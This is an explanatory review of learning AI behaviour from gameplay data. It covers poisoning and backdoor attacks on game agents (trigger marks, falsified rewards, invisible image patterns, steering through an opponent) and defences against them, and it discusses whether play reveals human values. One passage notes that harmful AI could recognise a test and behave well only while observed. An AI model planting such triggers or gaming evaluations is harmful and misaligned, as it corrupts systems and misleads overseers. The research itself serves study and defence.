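The sum runs over the five actions. Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability. The researchers showed the mark only when the entropy was below 0.005 and the most likely action was something other than accelerating. Entropy that low means that one action has a probability above 99.9%. These moments often have a single right action, such as turning in a sharp bend. With the same 100 uses, the average score fell to about −4,700, although results varied widely between runs.

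The attacker in this experiment had a lot of access. They could edit the dataset before training, and later insert the mark into the clone's view and read its action probabilities. The demonstrator was a program, which probably made the data more regular than human play. The results come from one game with five actions, while a real shooter game has many more, and players often perform several at once.

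It is not clear what share of a large human dataset an attacker would need to mark. In *NitroGen*'s 40,000 hours of video, 2.31% would be 924 hours, about as much as 19 average contributors supplied, out of 818. Supplying that much would be difficult for one person but not for an organised group. The share needed could be much lower or higher with other games and larger models.

### Falsified rewards and invisible changes

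Falsified scores can mislead a system that learns from recorded rewards, but not one trained by behaviour cloning, which doesn't use scores. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied a learner that receives a fixed set of records, each with a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that followed. The learner uses these records to estimate how each action changes the situation and what reward it brings, then calculates the best policy. The attacker could change only the rewards.

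One of their tests used a small grid with two exits. The near exit was worth 1 point and the far one 2, but each step took away a point, so the learner's best choice was the near exit. After the attack, it went to the far one. The changes to the rewards were small. Their overall size (the square root of the sum of squares) was 0.38, compared with 11.09 for the original rewards. In a vehicle simulation, changes of less than 1% by the same measure sent the vehicle to a different destination.

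Ma and colleagues also proved that in worlds small enough to list every situation and action, an attacker who can change rewards freely can make the system learn any policy they want. The result holds if each combination of situation and action appears in the records at least once. By contrast, the bonuses that Ng, Harada and Russell described never change the best policy.

The attacker in this work sees all the records and knows how the learner uses them. A player who throws a match also falsifies a reward, but only for their own match and without knowing the rest of the data. Thrown matches are therefore less likely to steer a learner towards a chosen behaviour than to make it slightly worse.

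An attacker's knowledge of the learner can matter even more when the changes are hard to see. In *Execute Order 66*, Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) altered the pictures used to train reinforcement learning agents on two Atari games. In Breakout, the simpler game, they altered 5% of the pictures and changed no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The trained agents then took the attacker's chosen action at least 97% of the time when a faint pattern of lines appeared on the screen. In Seaquest, which has 18 actions, they had to alter more of the data, and forcing an unsuitable action usually lowered the agent's normal score.

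The researchers calculated these changes from the agent's own parameters and had to keep recalculating them as it learned. When they used changes calculated from one Breakout agent on another, the attack failed, even though they had altered all the training data. The red square is easier for a person to spot, but an attacker could plant it without ever seeing the model that will train on the data.

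### Steering a learner by playing against it

An attacker may be able to influence what a system learns without tampering with any data. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) considers two agents in the same environment. One learns from rewards, and the attacker controls the other and changes its behavior during training.

In their simple example, the other agent chooses A or B. The learner gets 1 point for making the same choice, r points for doing nothing, and zero for choosing differently. If the other agent always chooses A, the learner learns to choose A. To make the learner do nothing instead, the attacker has the other agent choose A or B at random with equal chances. Either choice then earns the learner only half a point on average, so if r is 0.6, it does better by doing nothing.

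If r is 0.3, the attack can't work. However the other agent mixes A and B, one of them comes up at least half the time, so the learner can always earn at least half a point on average by choosing it. An attacker who could edit the rewards would raise r. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that even determining whether such an attack is possible is computationally hard in general.

They tested their methods in small simulations, including a navigation task with nine situations, a warehouse where one agent bought stock while the other set the demand, and two games in which the agents moved around a target. Their methods often steered the learner with smaller changes to the other agent's behaviour than simpler methods required. The attack became harder, and sometimes impossible, when the attacker controlled only part of the other agent's behaviour. An operator that supplies AI opponents to everyone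 has much more of this influence than a single player among millions, who would normally have very little.

### Could someone do it through play alone?

Mohammadi and colleagues point out that an attacker could also behave this way while someone is collecting data for later training. The effect on a clone would be less direct than in their experiments, because a clone copies the recorded player rather than looking for the best response to an opponent. The opponent can change which situations that player faces, and perhaps how they react, but can't choose their actions.

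The recorded player has more control. Someone could wear an unusual hat in the game and jump whenever it is in view, so that a clone might learn to do the same. Other people's play would weaken the link. Suppose the attacker records 1,000 frames with the hat and a jump, and other players record 9,000 frames with the same hat, 10% of them with a jump. Then 1,900 of the 10,000 frames with the hat include a jump, or 19%. If others supply only 100 frames with the hat, at the same rate of jumping, the figure is 1,010 out of 1,100, or 92%. A rare item would therefore work better than a common one. The red-square experiment makes this attack plausible but didn't test it, because the researchers edited the frames directly.

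People who publish videos can edit the picture before uploading it, as well as manipulate how they play. Anyone who trains on web video therefore gives each uploader the power to alter part of the dataset.

It is unclear whether anyone has done this to a real gameplay dataset. The four teams whose attacks appear here all used data and agents they had set up themselves, so their results show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they happen. A good test score would not rule out manipulation, since the clone trained on the red squares scored 839.

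### What the defences catch and miss

Deleting the recordings of banned accounts is an easy first step. It works only as well as the detection behind the bans, and a model may have trained on the recordings before the account is banned. It also keeps the recordings of honest players whose matches a cheater disrupted. Deleting whole matches would fix that but could discard most of the data. If 1% of players cheat and cheaters are spread randomly across matches, the chance that a 100-player match has no cheaters is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so about 63% of matches would be deleted.

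Limiting the hours taken from each account works well against the bots in the earlier example. With a limit of three hours a day, the 20 bots supply 60 hours instead of 400, and their share drops from 21% to about 4%. But their owner can open more accounts, and a total of 133 would again supply about 400 hours. The limit also discards some of the play of the most devoted people, who may be the most skilled. It does not stop an attacker who needs only a small amount of data.

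Some games save replays, which let the operator run the match again on its own server. This is a strong check against edited data. If someone has changed a score, the server will compute a different one, and if someone has added a red square to the video, the newly drawn frames won't contain it. But an aimbot's mouse movements are valid inputs, and they produce the same kills the second time. Thrown matches, bots and expert play on beginner accounts also pass. The unusual hat would pass too, because it was in the game. The server also needs the same version of the game that the player had, and most web video comes without a replay.

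Provenance means a record of where each piece of data came from: the account, the date, the version of the game and the software that recorded it. A digital signature added at the moment of recording can show that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the person was playing honestly or that there was a person at all. The record is most useful for changes made by the operator, provided it includes the relevant details. For PUBG, it would need to state whether a match included AI opponents and identify them. Researchers could then leave those matches out or train on them separately.

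Researchers can also train one model with a source of data and one without it, then compare the two. This is the only check here that measures the effect on the finished system, and it can catch problems nobody thought to look for, such as a group of bots whose play teaches the agent to walk in circles. However, testing each of *NitroGen*'s 818 contributors separately would take 818 training runs. Testing them in 20 groups would take only 20 runs, but would make a bad contributor harder to pick out.

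The comparison also depends on what the researchers measure. In the red-square experiment, leaving out the marked data would have changed the normal score by about two points, too little to notice. Comparing how the two models act on the same frames would reveal the difference, but only if some of those frames contained the mark. An attacker who spread the marked frames evenly over ten contributors would be even harder to catch. Removing any one contributor's data would leave nine tenths of the marked frames in place, and the retrained model would probably still accelerate when the square appeared.

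## Can people's values be read from how they play?

A player who gives their last medicine to a stranger may be kind, may expect a favour later, or may want a badge that the game awards for sharing. Anyone who wants to learn values from play has to tell these motives apart. They also have to show that people act in a game roughly as they do elsewhere, which is perhaps harder.

### Encultured AI's plan

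The most explicit proposal came from Encultured AI, a start-up that Andrew Critch and Nick Hay founded to work on AI safety. *Encultured AI Pre-planning, Part 1* (2022) described a platform where researchers could test AI systems among real users, who would know about the experiments. The company wanted to test whether an AI could learn what people want, cooperate with them and respect their boundaries, such as their skin, their homes and the subjects they consider taboo. It also wanted to place AI systems in simplified human-like cultures, because people pick up many of their values from those around them.

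All this needed a lot of people. The founders first thought of paying them, then decided to offer a service that people would want anyway. In *Part 2: Providing a Service*, Encultured compared six kinds of service:

| Service | Good source of data? | Can the company grow safely? | Geopolitically stabilising? | Can test physical help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Yes | Yes | Potentially | In simulation |
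| Healthcare | Hard to obtain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agriculture | Rather poor | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Therapy | Hard to obtain | Perhaps | Unclear | No |
| Social media | Yes | Perhaps | Not much | No |
| Education | Yes | With more difficulty | Not much | No |

"Grow safely" meant the company could follow market incentives and still build something that served its goals. Education did badly here because parents and states pay for it while children use it. The last column is about helping someone who has a body, which an AI can't do through a chat window. Healthcare nearly won, but privacy law made the data hard to get.

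Encultured AI chose video games partly because users "pay for what they find fun, and don't pay for what they don't", so a games company that follows its revenue should end up giving people what they enjoy. In the announcement that followed, the company also proposed a test for AI. An experimental system that ruins a game world where many people are having fun in different ways, by destroying what they have built or damaging the culture, probably shouldn't act on its own in the real world either. The company hoped eventually to challenge the leading AI laboratories to build an AI that could play the game in a way people "end up endorsing".

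### Addictive games, and an AI that knows it is in one

One reader objected to the argument about money, saying that games companies have an incentive to make their products as addictive as they can without putting off new players or causing a backlash. Retention loops such as daily log-in bonuses are an example. Another reader asked how the company would compete while pursuing goals other than giving players what they want. The answer was that testing whether an AI behaves well might be part of giving players what they want.

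That answer helps with an AI that annoys people, but not with one that keeps them playing longer than they would like. Payment is an ambiguous signal too, because some games sell ways to skip a dull wait, and players who buy them are paying to avoid part of the game. "Endorsing" sets a higher standard than fun or revenue, because people can look back on an evening of play and wish they had gone to bed. A company could ask players the next day whether they were glad they had played, but its income would still depend on whether they came back. When Encultured AI posted the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked what governance would settle conflicts between profit and mission.

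One commenter argued that once the AI under test works out that it is in a game, its behaviour there is basically no guide to its behaviour in reality, and that members of the public will make no effort to hide that it is a game. Restricting the game to a few experts might keep the secret but would produce too little data. Another reader agreed about the risk and thought the platform useful only for well-vetted models, with new ones tested under much higher security.

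The objection is stronger against passing the test than against failing it. Suppose that half of all candidate systems are harmful, and that harmful ones ruin the game 60% of the time while safe ones do so 5% of the time. Among the systems that pass, the harmful share is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 30%

so a pass lowers the risk from 50% to 30%. If harmful systems recognise the test and behave as well as safe ones, the share among those that pass stays at 50%. A system that wrecks the game even when it could have recognised the test is still a system to worry about.

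What players enjoy also depends on the game. Players of a game about betrayal may enjoy an AI that lies to them and find a cautious, honest one boring. Encultured planned a game that would reward cooperation more than other games do, which would have narrowed the gap between fun and good behavior, but only in that game.

### The difficulty of making the game

The bluntest comments were about game design. One reader, who had watched several amateur teams fail, found plenty about AI on the company's website but nothing about what players would do. He estimated an 80% or so chance that the founders would be shocked by the difficulty and give up within a year, and suggested that they build AI for existing studios instead. On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone asked why the company didn't use Minecraft or Terraria, which already have players and are easy to modify. A reader of the first post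 gave the plan a 90% chance of failing, mainly because a capable AI might learn to deceive and seek power, which testing in a game would not prevent.

Brandon Reinhart's place on the team was a good answer to part of this. He had worked on Unreal Tournament at Epic Games and on Team Fortress 2 and Dota 2 at Valve. The sceptic accepted that he had missed Reinhart's involvement, but still had no idea what the game was about.

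By 2024 the company had moved into healthcare, and a reader asked Critch for a postmortem of the game. Critch explained his choice of healthcare in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He thinks that even if people keep control of the first very capable AI systems, the economy may gradually come to serve machines instead of humans. He therefore wants to strengthen industries that exist for people. Healthcare appeals to him because it adds years of healthy life, forces developers to work out how an AI can look after someone while respecting their consent, and is unlikely to alarm a rival country. He adds that ideas about health apply to cells, families and whole societies, and that he expects his company to do some good for patients.

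These are reasons in favour of healthcare, and none is a verdict on the game. One does revise the earlier comparison. In 2022 the company thought games could be geopolitically stabilising, but in 2024 Critch listed entertainment, along with education, as something a rival might fear as propaganda.

The move also changed the role of data. According to a description of the service under the Alignment Forum copy of the post, the company gathers a patient's medical records, researches a question and helps prepare for a doctor's appointment, all without training AI on sensitive patient data. This avoids the privacy problem that had counted against healthcare in 2022, but it also gives up a large part of the game's purpose, collecting data on how people behave. The plan therefore never got a proper test, and because start-ups abandon games for many reasons, its end is weak evidence about whether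 play reveals values.

### Armstrong's request for data

Two years before Encultured's posts, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong asked for similar data in *Databases of human behaviour and preferences* (2020). He wanted records of more than a thousand real people making non-trivial decisions in fairly simple circumstances, such as playing simple games or solving puzzles, so that he could work on deducing their preferences.

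People suggested Minecraft recordings, online auctions, poker, elections and dating sites. Charlie Steiner thought games with a score were a dull stand-in for what people value. He preferred games with aesthetic choices, such as The Sims, in which players build houses and run the lives of the people in them. But an open-ended game offers so many possible actions that each choice is harder to interpret, while in chess the options are clear but nearly everyone is trying to win.

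Gordon Seidoh Worley also replied, saying he had won a 2018 challenge about building such a dataset by arguing that the approach wouldn't work. Armstrong had already co-written a proof that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want. His position is consistent, because the proof doesn't rule out inferring values from data combined with assumptions about how people make decisions.

### What one act of help shows

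A small example shows which assumptions matter. A player can help a partner at a cost of c points. The partner gains v points, and the game pays the helper a bonus of b. Let α be the weight the player gives to the partner's points compared with their own, so that 0 means indifference and 1 means both count equally. Helping changes the player's own total by b − c, and the partner's gain is worth αv to the player. The player helps when

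αv + b − c ≥ 0, which means α ≥ (c − b)/v

If c = 3 and v = 4, helping without a bonus shows that α is at least 0.75, which is a good deal of concern for a stranger. A bonus of 1 lowers this threshold to 0.5. A bonus of 3 lowers it to zero, because even a player who cares nothing for the partner then loses nothing by helping. Helping is then no evidence of concern for others. It only suggests that the player isn't spiteful, and a refusal would be more informative.

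A single choice sets only one limit on α. If the player helps when the partner gains 4 points but refuses when the partner gains 3, with no bonus either time, then α lies between 0.75 and 1. A designer can narrow this range by varying how many points the player gives up and how many the partner gains. Ordinary games rarely vary these amounts systematically, which is a reason to build a game for this purpose instead of collecting clips.

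The game's software records the official bonus, but not the rewards a player expects from other people. If the player expects the partner to return the favour half the time, and the favour would be worth 6 points, the expected return is 3 points, which has the same effect as a bonus of 3. A good reputation in a guild or an audience watching a stream can also act as a bonus.

People also make mistakes and change their minds. The usual way to allow for this is to assume that they choose better options more often but not always:

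P(help) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(αv + b − c))

where β measures how consistently the player acts on their preferences. Suppose a player helps 73% of the time when c = 3, v = 4 and b = 0. If β is 1, that fits an α of 1. If β is 2, it fits 0.875, and if β is a half, it fits 1.25. One rate of helping can't separate concern from consistency, but two can. When the partner gains only 2 points, these three players would help about 27%, 8% and 44% of the time.

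### Ambiguity that more recordings can remove

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have long known that several rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits whatever the player did. Multiplying all rewards by ten also leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, but this is harmless because the player's order of preferences stays the same.

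Some of the harmful ambiguity goes away if researchers watch the same person in different situations, as in the example with two rates of helping. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves this more generally for an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied, which leads to the same kind of noisy behaviour as the formula above. Researchers can recover the agent's reward up to a constant if they see it pursue that reward in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors. A game designer can change the environment between levels, but can't easily change how much a player discounts the future.

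Reading people's values from how they play depends on having the right model of how they turn preferences into actions. That relationship is practically impossible to capture with a simple model, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The paper derives exact conditions for how far a person's behavior can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward goes wrong.

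A systematic mistake can do this even in the helping example. Suppose the player misread the rules and thinks they lose 1 point by helping, when they actually lose 3. They help whenever α is at least 0.25, but a researcher who sees them help and uses the true loss will conclude that α is at least 0.75. Seeing the player make the same choice many more times would only make the researcher more confident in that conclusion.

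### Goals and errors in pursuing them

The most general result about such mistakes comes from Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe a person by a reward R, for what the person wants, and a planner p, for how the person turns wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and blunders. What anyone can observe is the policy, the result of applying the planner to the reward:

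π = p(R)

A researcher who knows a player's policy (how the player would act in every situation) still can't infer the player's reward (what the player values) from it alone. Any reward is compatible with the policy, because there is always some planner (a rule for turning rewards into behaviour) that would produce the policy from that reward. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and always return the same policy. Further recordings can't help, because the result already assumes that the researcher knows the whole policy.

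An obvious response is that a planner of that kind is silly, and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. This is how people usually deal with the fact that infinitely many theories fit any set of data. Mindermann and Armstrong measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found that simplicity favours the wrong answers. Some of the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are:

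- The person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- At each moment, the person wants only to do exactly what they are doing.
- At each moment, the person wants anything except what they are doing, and always picks the worst option by their own standards.

A program for any of these explanations is little longer than a description of the behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter, because it has to reproduce the behaviour. A sensible account of a human being, with real goals and hundreds of separate biases, contains extra information and so takes a longer program.

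Ruling out the silly explanations by hand would not be enough either. Suppose we reverse both parts of the sensible explanation, so that the person wants the opposite of what we thought and plans as badly as possible. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is identical, and the program is only slightly longer. A player who heals a stranger is either a kind person acting competently or a cruel one who gets everything wrong, and we can't tell which from the recordings or by applying a general preference for simplicity.

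An AI that picked the wrong explanation could do great harm. Using an earlier theorem, Mindermann and Armstrong showed that acting on a reward that merely fits the behaviour can lose at least half as much as the worst possible policy would. Their argument about simplicity depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is very short. They admit that "reasonable" has no settled definition.

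Designers can get around this problem by adding normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's goals or planning that observation can't supply. People constantly make such assumptions about one another, and we must share some of them, because we often agree about who is being irrational. The theorem is therefore no reason to give up on learning from play. But the values a system infers will depend partly on what its designers assumed, and collecting more hours of play won't test those assumptions.

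Asking players what they wanted doesn't formally avoid the problem, because answering a question is also behaviour. But assuming that people mostly tell the truth about a low-stakes choice is more modest than assuming that they play optimally.

### Trying to learn people's mistakes

Some assumptions are weak enough to be believable. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether an AI could learn people's biases instead of having its designers specify them. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A system that assumes people's errors are random can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. One that wrongly assumes the student overvalues short-term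 pleasure may conclude that they enjoy writing all night, and might delete the draft so they can enjoy writing it again.

The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption alone can't show what the person wants, because someone who plans perfectly for one reward behaves just like someone who plans as badly as possible for the opposite reward. The researchers therefore also assumed either that people plan almost optimally or that they already know what the person wants in some of the tasks. In the second case, the researchers can learn the person's mistakes from those tasks and apply that knowledge to the rest.

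Shah and colleagues tried both versions on simulated people who walked around a small grid with good and bad squares. Some gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and others could see only a few steps ahead. A neural network learned to imitate their planning, and the researchers then used it to infer the reward from the behaviour. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this hurt the results far more than learning the bias helped, even when the researchers knew some of the rewards. They concluded that for the foreseeable future, systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

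Shah and colleagues' version with known rewards would suit a game fairly well. A designer could include levels with an obvious aim, such as reaching an exit before the water rises, to learn how each player misjudges distance or risk, and then take those errors into account when interpreting the player's choices about helping. The main weakness is that this assumes people plan the same way in both situations. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. For example, a player who is careful when escaping the water may be careless when dealing with strangers.

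The network's inaccuracy is a technical limit that better planners may have reduced since 2019. Technical improvements would not remove the need for assumptions, even in a system trained on every clip ever recorded.

### Players at the end of their world

Even a perfect account of what players want would only describe what they want in the game. Experiments and field studies can test whether those wants carry over to the rest of life, but the evidence from video games comes mostly from unusual events.

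Before releasing ArcheAge, a Korean online role-playing game, the developer ran a trial that would end with every character being deleted. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) analysed 270 million records of players' actions during the trial. It treated the last days as a stand-in for the end of the world, since nothing a player did then would have lasting consequences in the game.

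A small number of players became more likely to kill others, but most did not turn violent, and chat within groups became happier towards the end. However, players completed far fewer quests and largely stopped improving their characters. The paper's title refers to a saying, often credited to Martin Luther, that he would plant an apple tree even if the world were to end tomorrow.

Most people still left each other alone even though punishment had lost most of its force, which is a hopeful sign. Sociologists such as Enrico Quarantelli have found similar behavior in real disasters, where panic and looting are rarer than people expect. The study also recorded what a very large number of people did, whereas a survey about the apocalypse would only record what they imagine they would do.

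The same records also have more mundane explanations. Suppose a quest takes 10 points of effort and makes each remaining day of play 1 point better. It is worth doing with 30 days left but not with three, so a player with constant values would stop doing quests as the end approached. The fall in effort shows that players understood the timetable, but it is weak evidence of despair. Players may have stayed peaceful because they were decent, or because they had never much enjoyed killing strangers. Those who stayed until the last day may also have been the ones who enjoyed the company of other players.

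Above all, the players were not going to die. They lost characters they had always expected to lose, and many could look forward to playing the finished game. The study has no data on what the same people did when something they cared about outside the game was ending, so it can't show whether the behaviour carries over.

### The Corrupted Blood outbreak

A more famous case arose by accident in World of Warcraft. In September 2005 its developer, Blizzard, added a monster that infected attackers with a disease called Corrupted Blood, which spread to anyone standing close by. Blizzard meant the disease to stay in the monster's lair, but players' animal companions carried it to the cities. It killed weak characters within seconds. Computer-controlled shopkeepers caught it without dying and passed it on. Blizzard tried to set up quarantines, which players ignored or evaded, and ended the outbreak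 by resetting the affected servers and changing the game.

Players seemed to react much as people do in real outbreaks. Some with healing powers went to help the sick, many fled the cities, some came out of curiosity, and a few spread the disease on purpose. In *The Untapped Potential of Virtual Game Worlds to Shed Light on Real World Epidemics*, Lofgren and Fefferman (2007) argued that epidemiologists could learn from this behavior, because their models need assumptions about how people will act in an outbreak and it would be unethical to release a disease to find out. Fefferman was particularly struck by the curious visitors, because models had generally left them out. In a commentary the same year, Ran Balicer compared the players' animal companions to animals that carry real diseases, and the game's instant travel to air travel.

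Critics pointed out that a player who dies in World of Warcraft loses only a few minutes. Blizzard itself described World of Warcraft as first and foremost a game, never designed to mirror the real world. Suppose someone would give up an hour to see the infected city. If visiting it in the game carries a 90% chance of dying and losing five minutes, the expected loss is four and a half minutes, so they go. If visiting it in a real outbreak carries a one in a thousand chance of losing 40 years of life, the expected loss is about 15 days, so they stay at home. The same curiosity leads to opposite choices, so it would be a mistake to copy the rate of visits from the game into a model of an epidemic.

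The players who infected others deliberately were the most disputed part. Hardly anyone does this in real life, so the comparison between the game and real epidemics seemed to fail. After COVID-19 arrived, Lofgren told *PC Gamer* that knowingly ignoring the risk of infecting someone is quite close to infecting them deliberately. That is a fair point about the effect on the victim, but it is less convincing about values, because a person who goes to a concert with a cough wants to hear the music, while the player wanted to see strangers' characters die.

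The strongest version of the defenders' claim is a modest one, that the outbreak drew attention to a kind of behaviour the models lacked and researchers could then look for it in real epidemics. Researchers can't use the outbreak to estimate how common the behaviour is, because no server records of who infected whom have been published and the accounts rely largely on what players remembered and posted.

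### Do generous players give more in real life?

Economists have observed the same people in a game and outside it, which was not possible in either of these cases. Their games are much simpler than World of Warcraft. In the dictator game, for example, one person receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say.

Students at the University of Zurich decide every semester whether to contribute to two social funds. *Do People Behave in Experiments as in the Field?* (Benz and Meier, 2008) compared these decisions with what the same students gave in an experiment. The correlation was between 0.25 and 0.4, so the experiment gave some indication of which students were more generous outside it. But it greatly exaggerated how generous they were overall. Even students who had not contributed to the funds in earlier years gave away more than half of their money in the experiment.

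In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) had people play several social preference games, then put them in situations where they could help someone, such as by giving to charity or carrying boxes. They also asked about past good deeds. Choices in the games did little to explain either the help people gave or the good deeds they reported. The researchers also reviewed earlier studies and found an average correlation of about 0.14 between choices in the games and behavior outside them. Only around two in five of the reported correlations were statistically significant.

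These correlations are easier to judge as predictions. If generosity in the game and in life together follow a bell curve with correlation r, someone in the more generous half of players has a chance of

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

of also being in the more generous half outside. For r = 0.14 this is 54%, where a coin toss would give 50%. For r = 0.4, the top of the Zurich range, it is 63%.

People seem to behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Winking and Mizer (2013), in *Natural-Field Dictator Game Shows No Altruistic Giving*, had an actor give casino chips to people waiting at bus stops in Las Vegas, with another stranger standing nearby. Nobody who thought this was ordinary life shared the chips, but some of those who knew it was an experiment did. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, list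 scrutiny, small stakes and unfamiliar settings among the main reasons to distrust laboratory games. Players who know that a company is recording them to learn about human values would be under the same kind of scrutiny.

The evidence on the other side comes mostly from games that closely resemble a problem the players face. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) studied 49 groups that manage forests together in Ethiopia. The forests were in better condition in groups where more members cooperated in an experiment as long as others did too. Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011) found that Brazilian fishers who cooperated more in an experiment also used equipment that let more of the young catch escape. These fishers are unlikely to have accepted a smaller catch just to impress researchers.

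Karlan (2005) had borrowers in Peru play a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenter increases it, and the receiver decides how much to return. Receivers who returned more were more likely to repay their real loans over the following year, while senders who sent more were less likely to repay theirs. Karlan suggests that the amount sent, which looks like a measure of trust, partly measured a willingness to gamble. Karlan could not have inferred this from the game without the repayment records.

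Part of the weakness in the general results is due to measurement. A single choice in a dictator game is a noisy sign of generosity, and so is a single chance to carry someone's boxes. If r* is the correlation between the underlying traits, and each measure has a reliability between 0 and 1, the correlation that researchers observe is

r = r* × √(reliability in the game × reliability in life)

If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.14 would mean an underlying correlation of 0.28. A video game can record hundreds of choices per player instead of one, which would make the in-game measure much more reliable. If its reliability rose to nearly 1, the observed correlation would rise to about 0.2.

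This is probably the best argument for using video games, but the gain is small. The argument also depends on the extra choices measuring the same trait. A dictator game gives people no character to play, but in many video games they play a bandit or a warlord. If someone spends forty hours robbing villages, the hundreds of recorded robberies measure very reliably how that person plays a bandit, but they may have nothing to do with how the person treats their neighbours.

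## Does learning from play make a system prosocial?

A system can learn from a game to coordinate, which means fitting its actions to a partner's when both want the same outcome. Prosocial behaviour, by contrast, means giving something up to benefit others. A system that does both in a game may still behave badly outside it.

Two cooks who share a score lose nothing by helping each other, so a program that maximises its own points will help too. Helping requires a sacrifice only when the players' interests differ. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) similarly divides the research into team games, where all the agents receive one shared reward, and mixed-motive games, where each agent receives its own.

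### Cooking with a stranger

Many experiments on coordinating with people use a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about working in a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced the first version in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks move around a small grid, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it for 20 points. Each cook can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it.

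Self-play worked well in Go, but it works badly for cooperation. Carroll and colleagues explain why with two tiny games. In the competitive one, the agent expects a perfect opponent and takes the branch that guarantees it 3 points, then gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, the agent takes the branch where a perfect partner would bring them both 8 points, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst possible result.

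Agents that train only with each other can also develop private conventions. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, some programs learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, a convention no person would immediately understand.

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens, split the recordings into two sets, and trained a clone, a model that imitates human players, on each set. One clone was the training partner for a new agent, which learned by reinforcement to score as highly as possible alongside it. The other clone stood in for a person in the tests. The agent trained with a clone did much better with this stand-in than agents trained by self-play. A clone used directly as the agent came in between.

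With real people the pattern was similar but weaker. The agent trained on human data did better than the self-play agents in most kitchens, and significantly better in some. The clones it used as models of people were crude. They sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, until a hand-written rule made them take a random action. They also predicted real players poorly. Training with a clone still helped, mainly because the agent learned to adapt to its partner's actions.

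An agent can also learn that flexibility without human recordings. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 agents by self-play, each from different random starting parameters. They saved every agent at three stages: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. This gave them 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill. A new agent then learned to play well with all of them. The partners stayed fixed, so the new agent had to do all the adapting. Strouse and colleagues call the method fictitious co-play.

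Training with unskilled partners made a large difference. When the new agent played with a clone of a human player, the pair delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 if the agent had trained only with fully trained partners. With an untrained partner that acted more or less at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Then 114 people played with agents from each training method. Agents trained by fictitious co-play scored higher than those trained by self-play or with a human clone, and people preferred them as partners.

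The 96 partners varied in skill and habits but not in preferences. *Overcooked* can also include tomatoes, and in one kitchen tomato soup takes many extra moves, so agents that train for points alone make only onion soup. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), when a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent spoils it because none of its training partners ever made one. To fix this, the paper adds partners with preferences that the score doesn't favour. Someone has to think of those preferences first, whereas recordings of people may already contain them.

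### Generating partners from recordings

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, tried to cover more of the ways people play by generating practice partners. Their method, GAMMA, has two parts. An encoder reads a recorded game and compresses the player's style into a short list of numbers, z. A decoder then predicts the player's next action from z and the play so far. Training looks for the model with the highest value of

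Σ log p(aₜ | z, earlier play) − β · KL(q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I))

The sum is behaviour cloning with z as an extra input. The other term measures how far the encoder's styles are from a standard bell curve, and β sets the weight of this term. Keeping the styles close to the curve makes a randomly drawn z likely to give a plausible player, including players whose style lies between those in the recordings.

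The recordings can come from programs, people or both. If there are only a few human games, the team trains the model on games between programs, fine-tunes it on the human games, and then samples z from around the average human style.

Liang and colleagues had 80 people play one-minute games with nine agents in two difficult kitchens. In Counter Circuit, the cooks can carry onions round a central counter or pass them across it. Multi-strategy Counter adds tomatoes, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the soup. The table gives average scores for most of the agents.

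| What the agent practised with | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play partners | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| The same, with GAMMA | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| A more varied pool of programs | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| The same, with GAMMA | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Clone of human players | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Human games, with GAMMA | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Varied pool and human games, with GAMMA | 91.1 | 93.1 |

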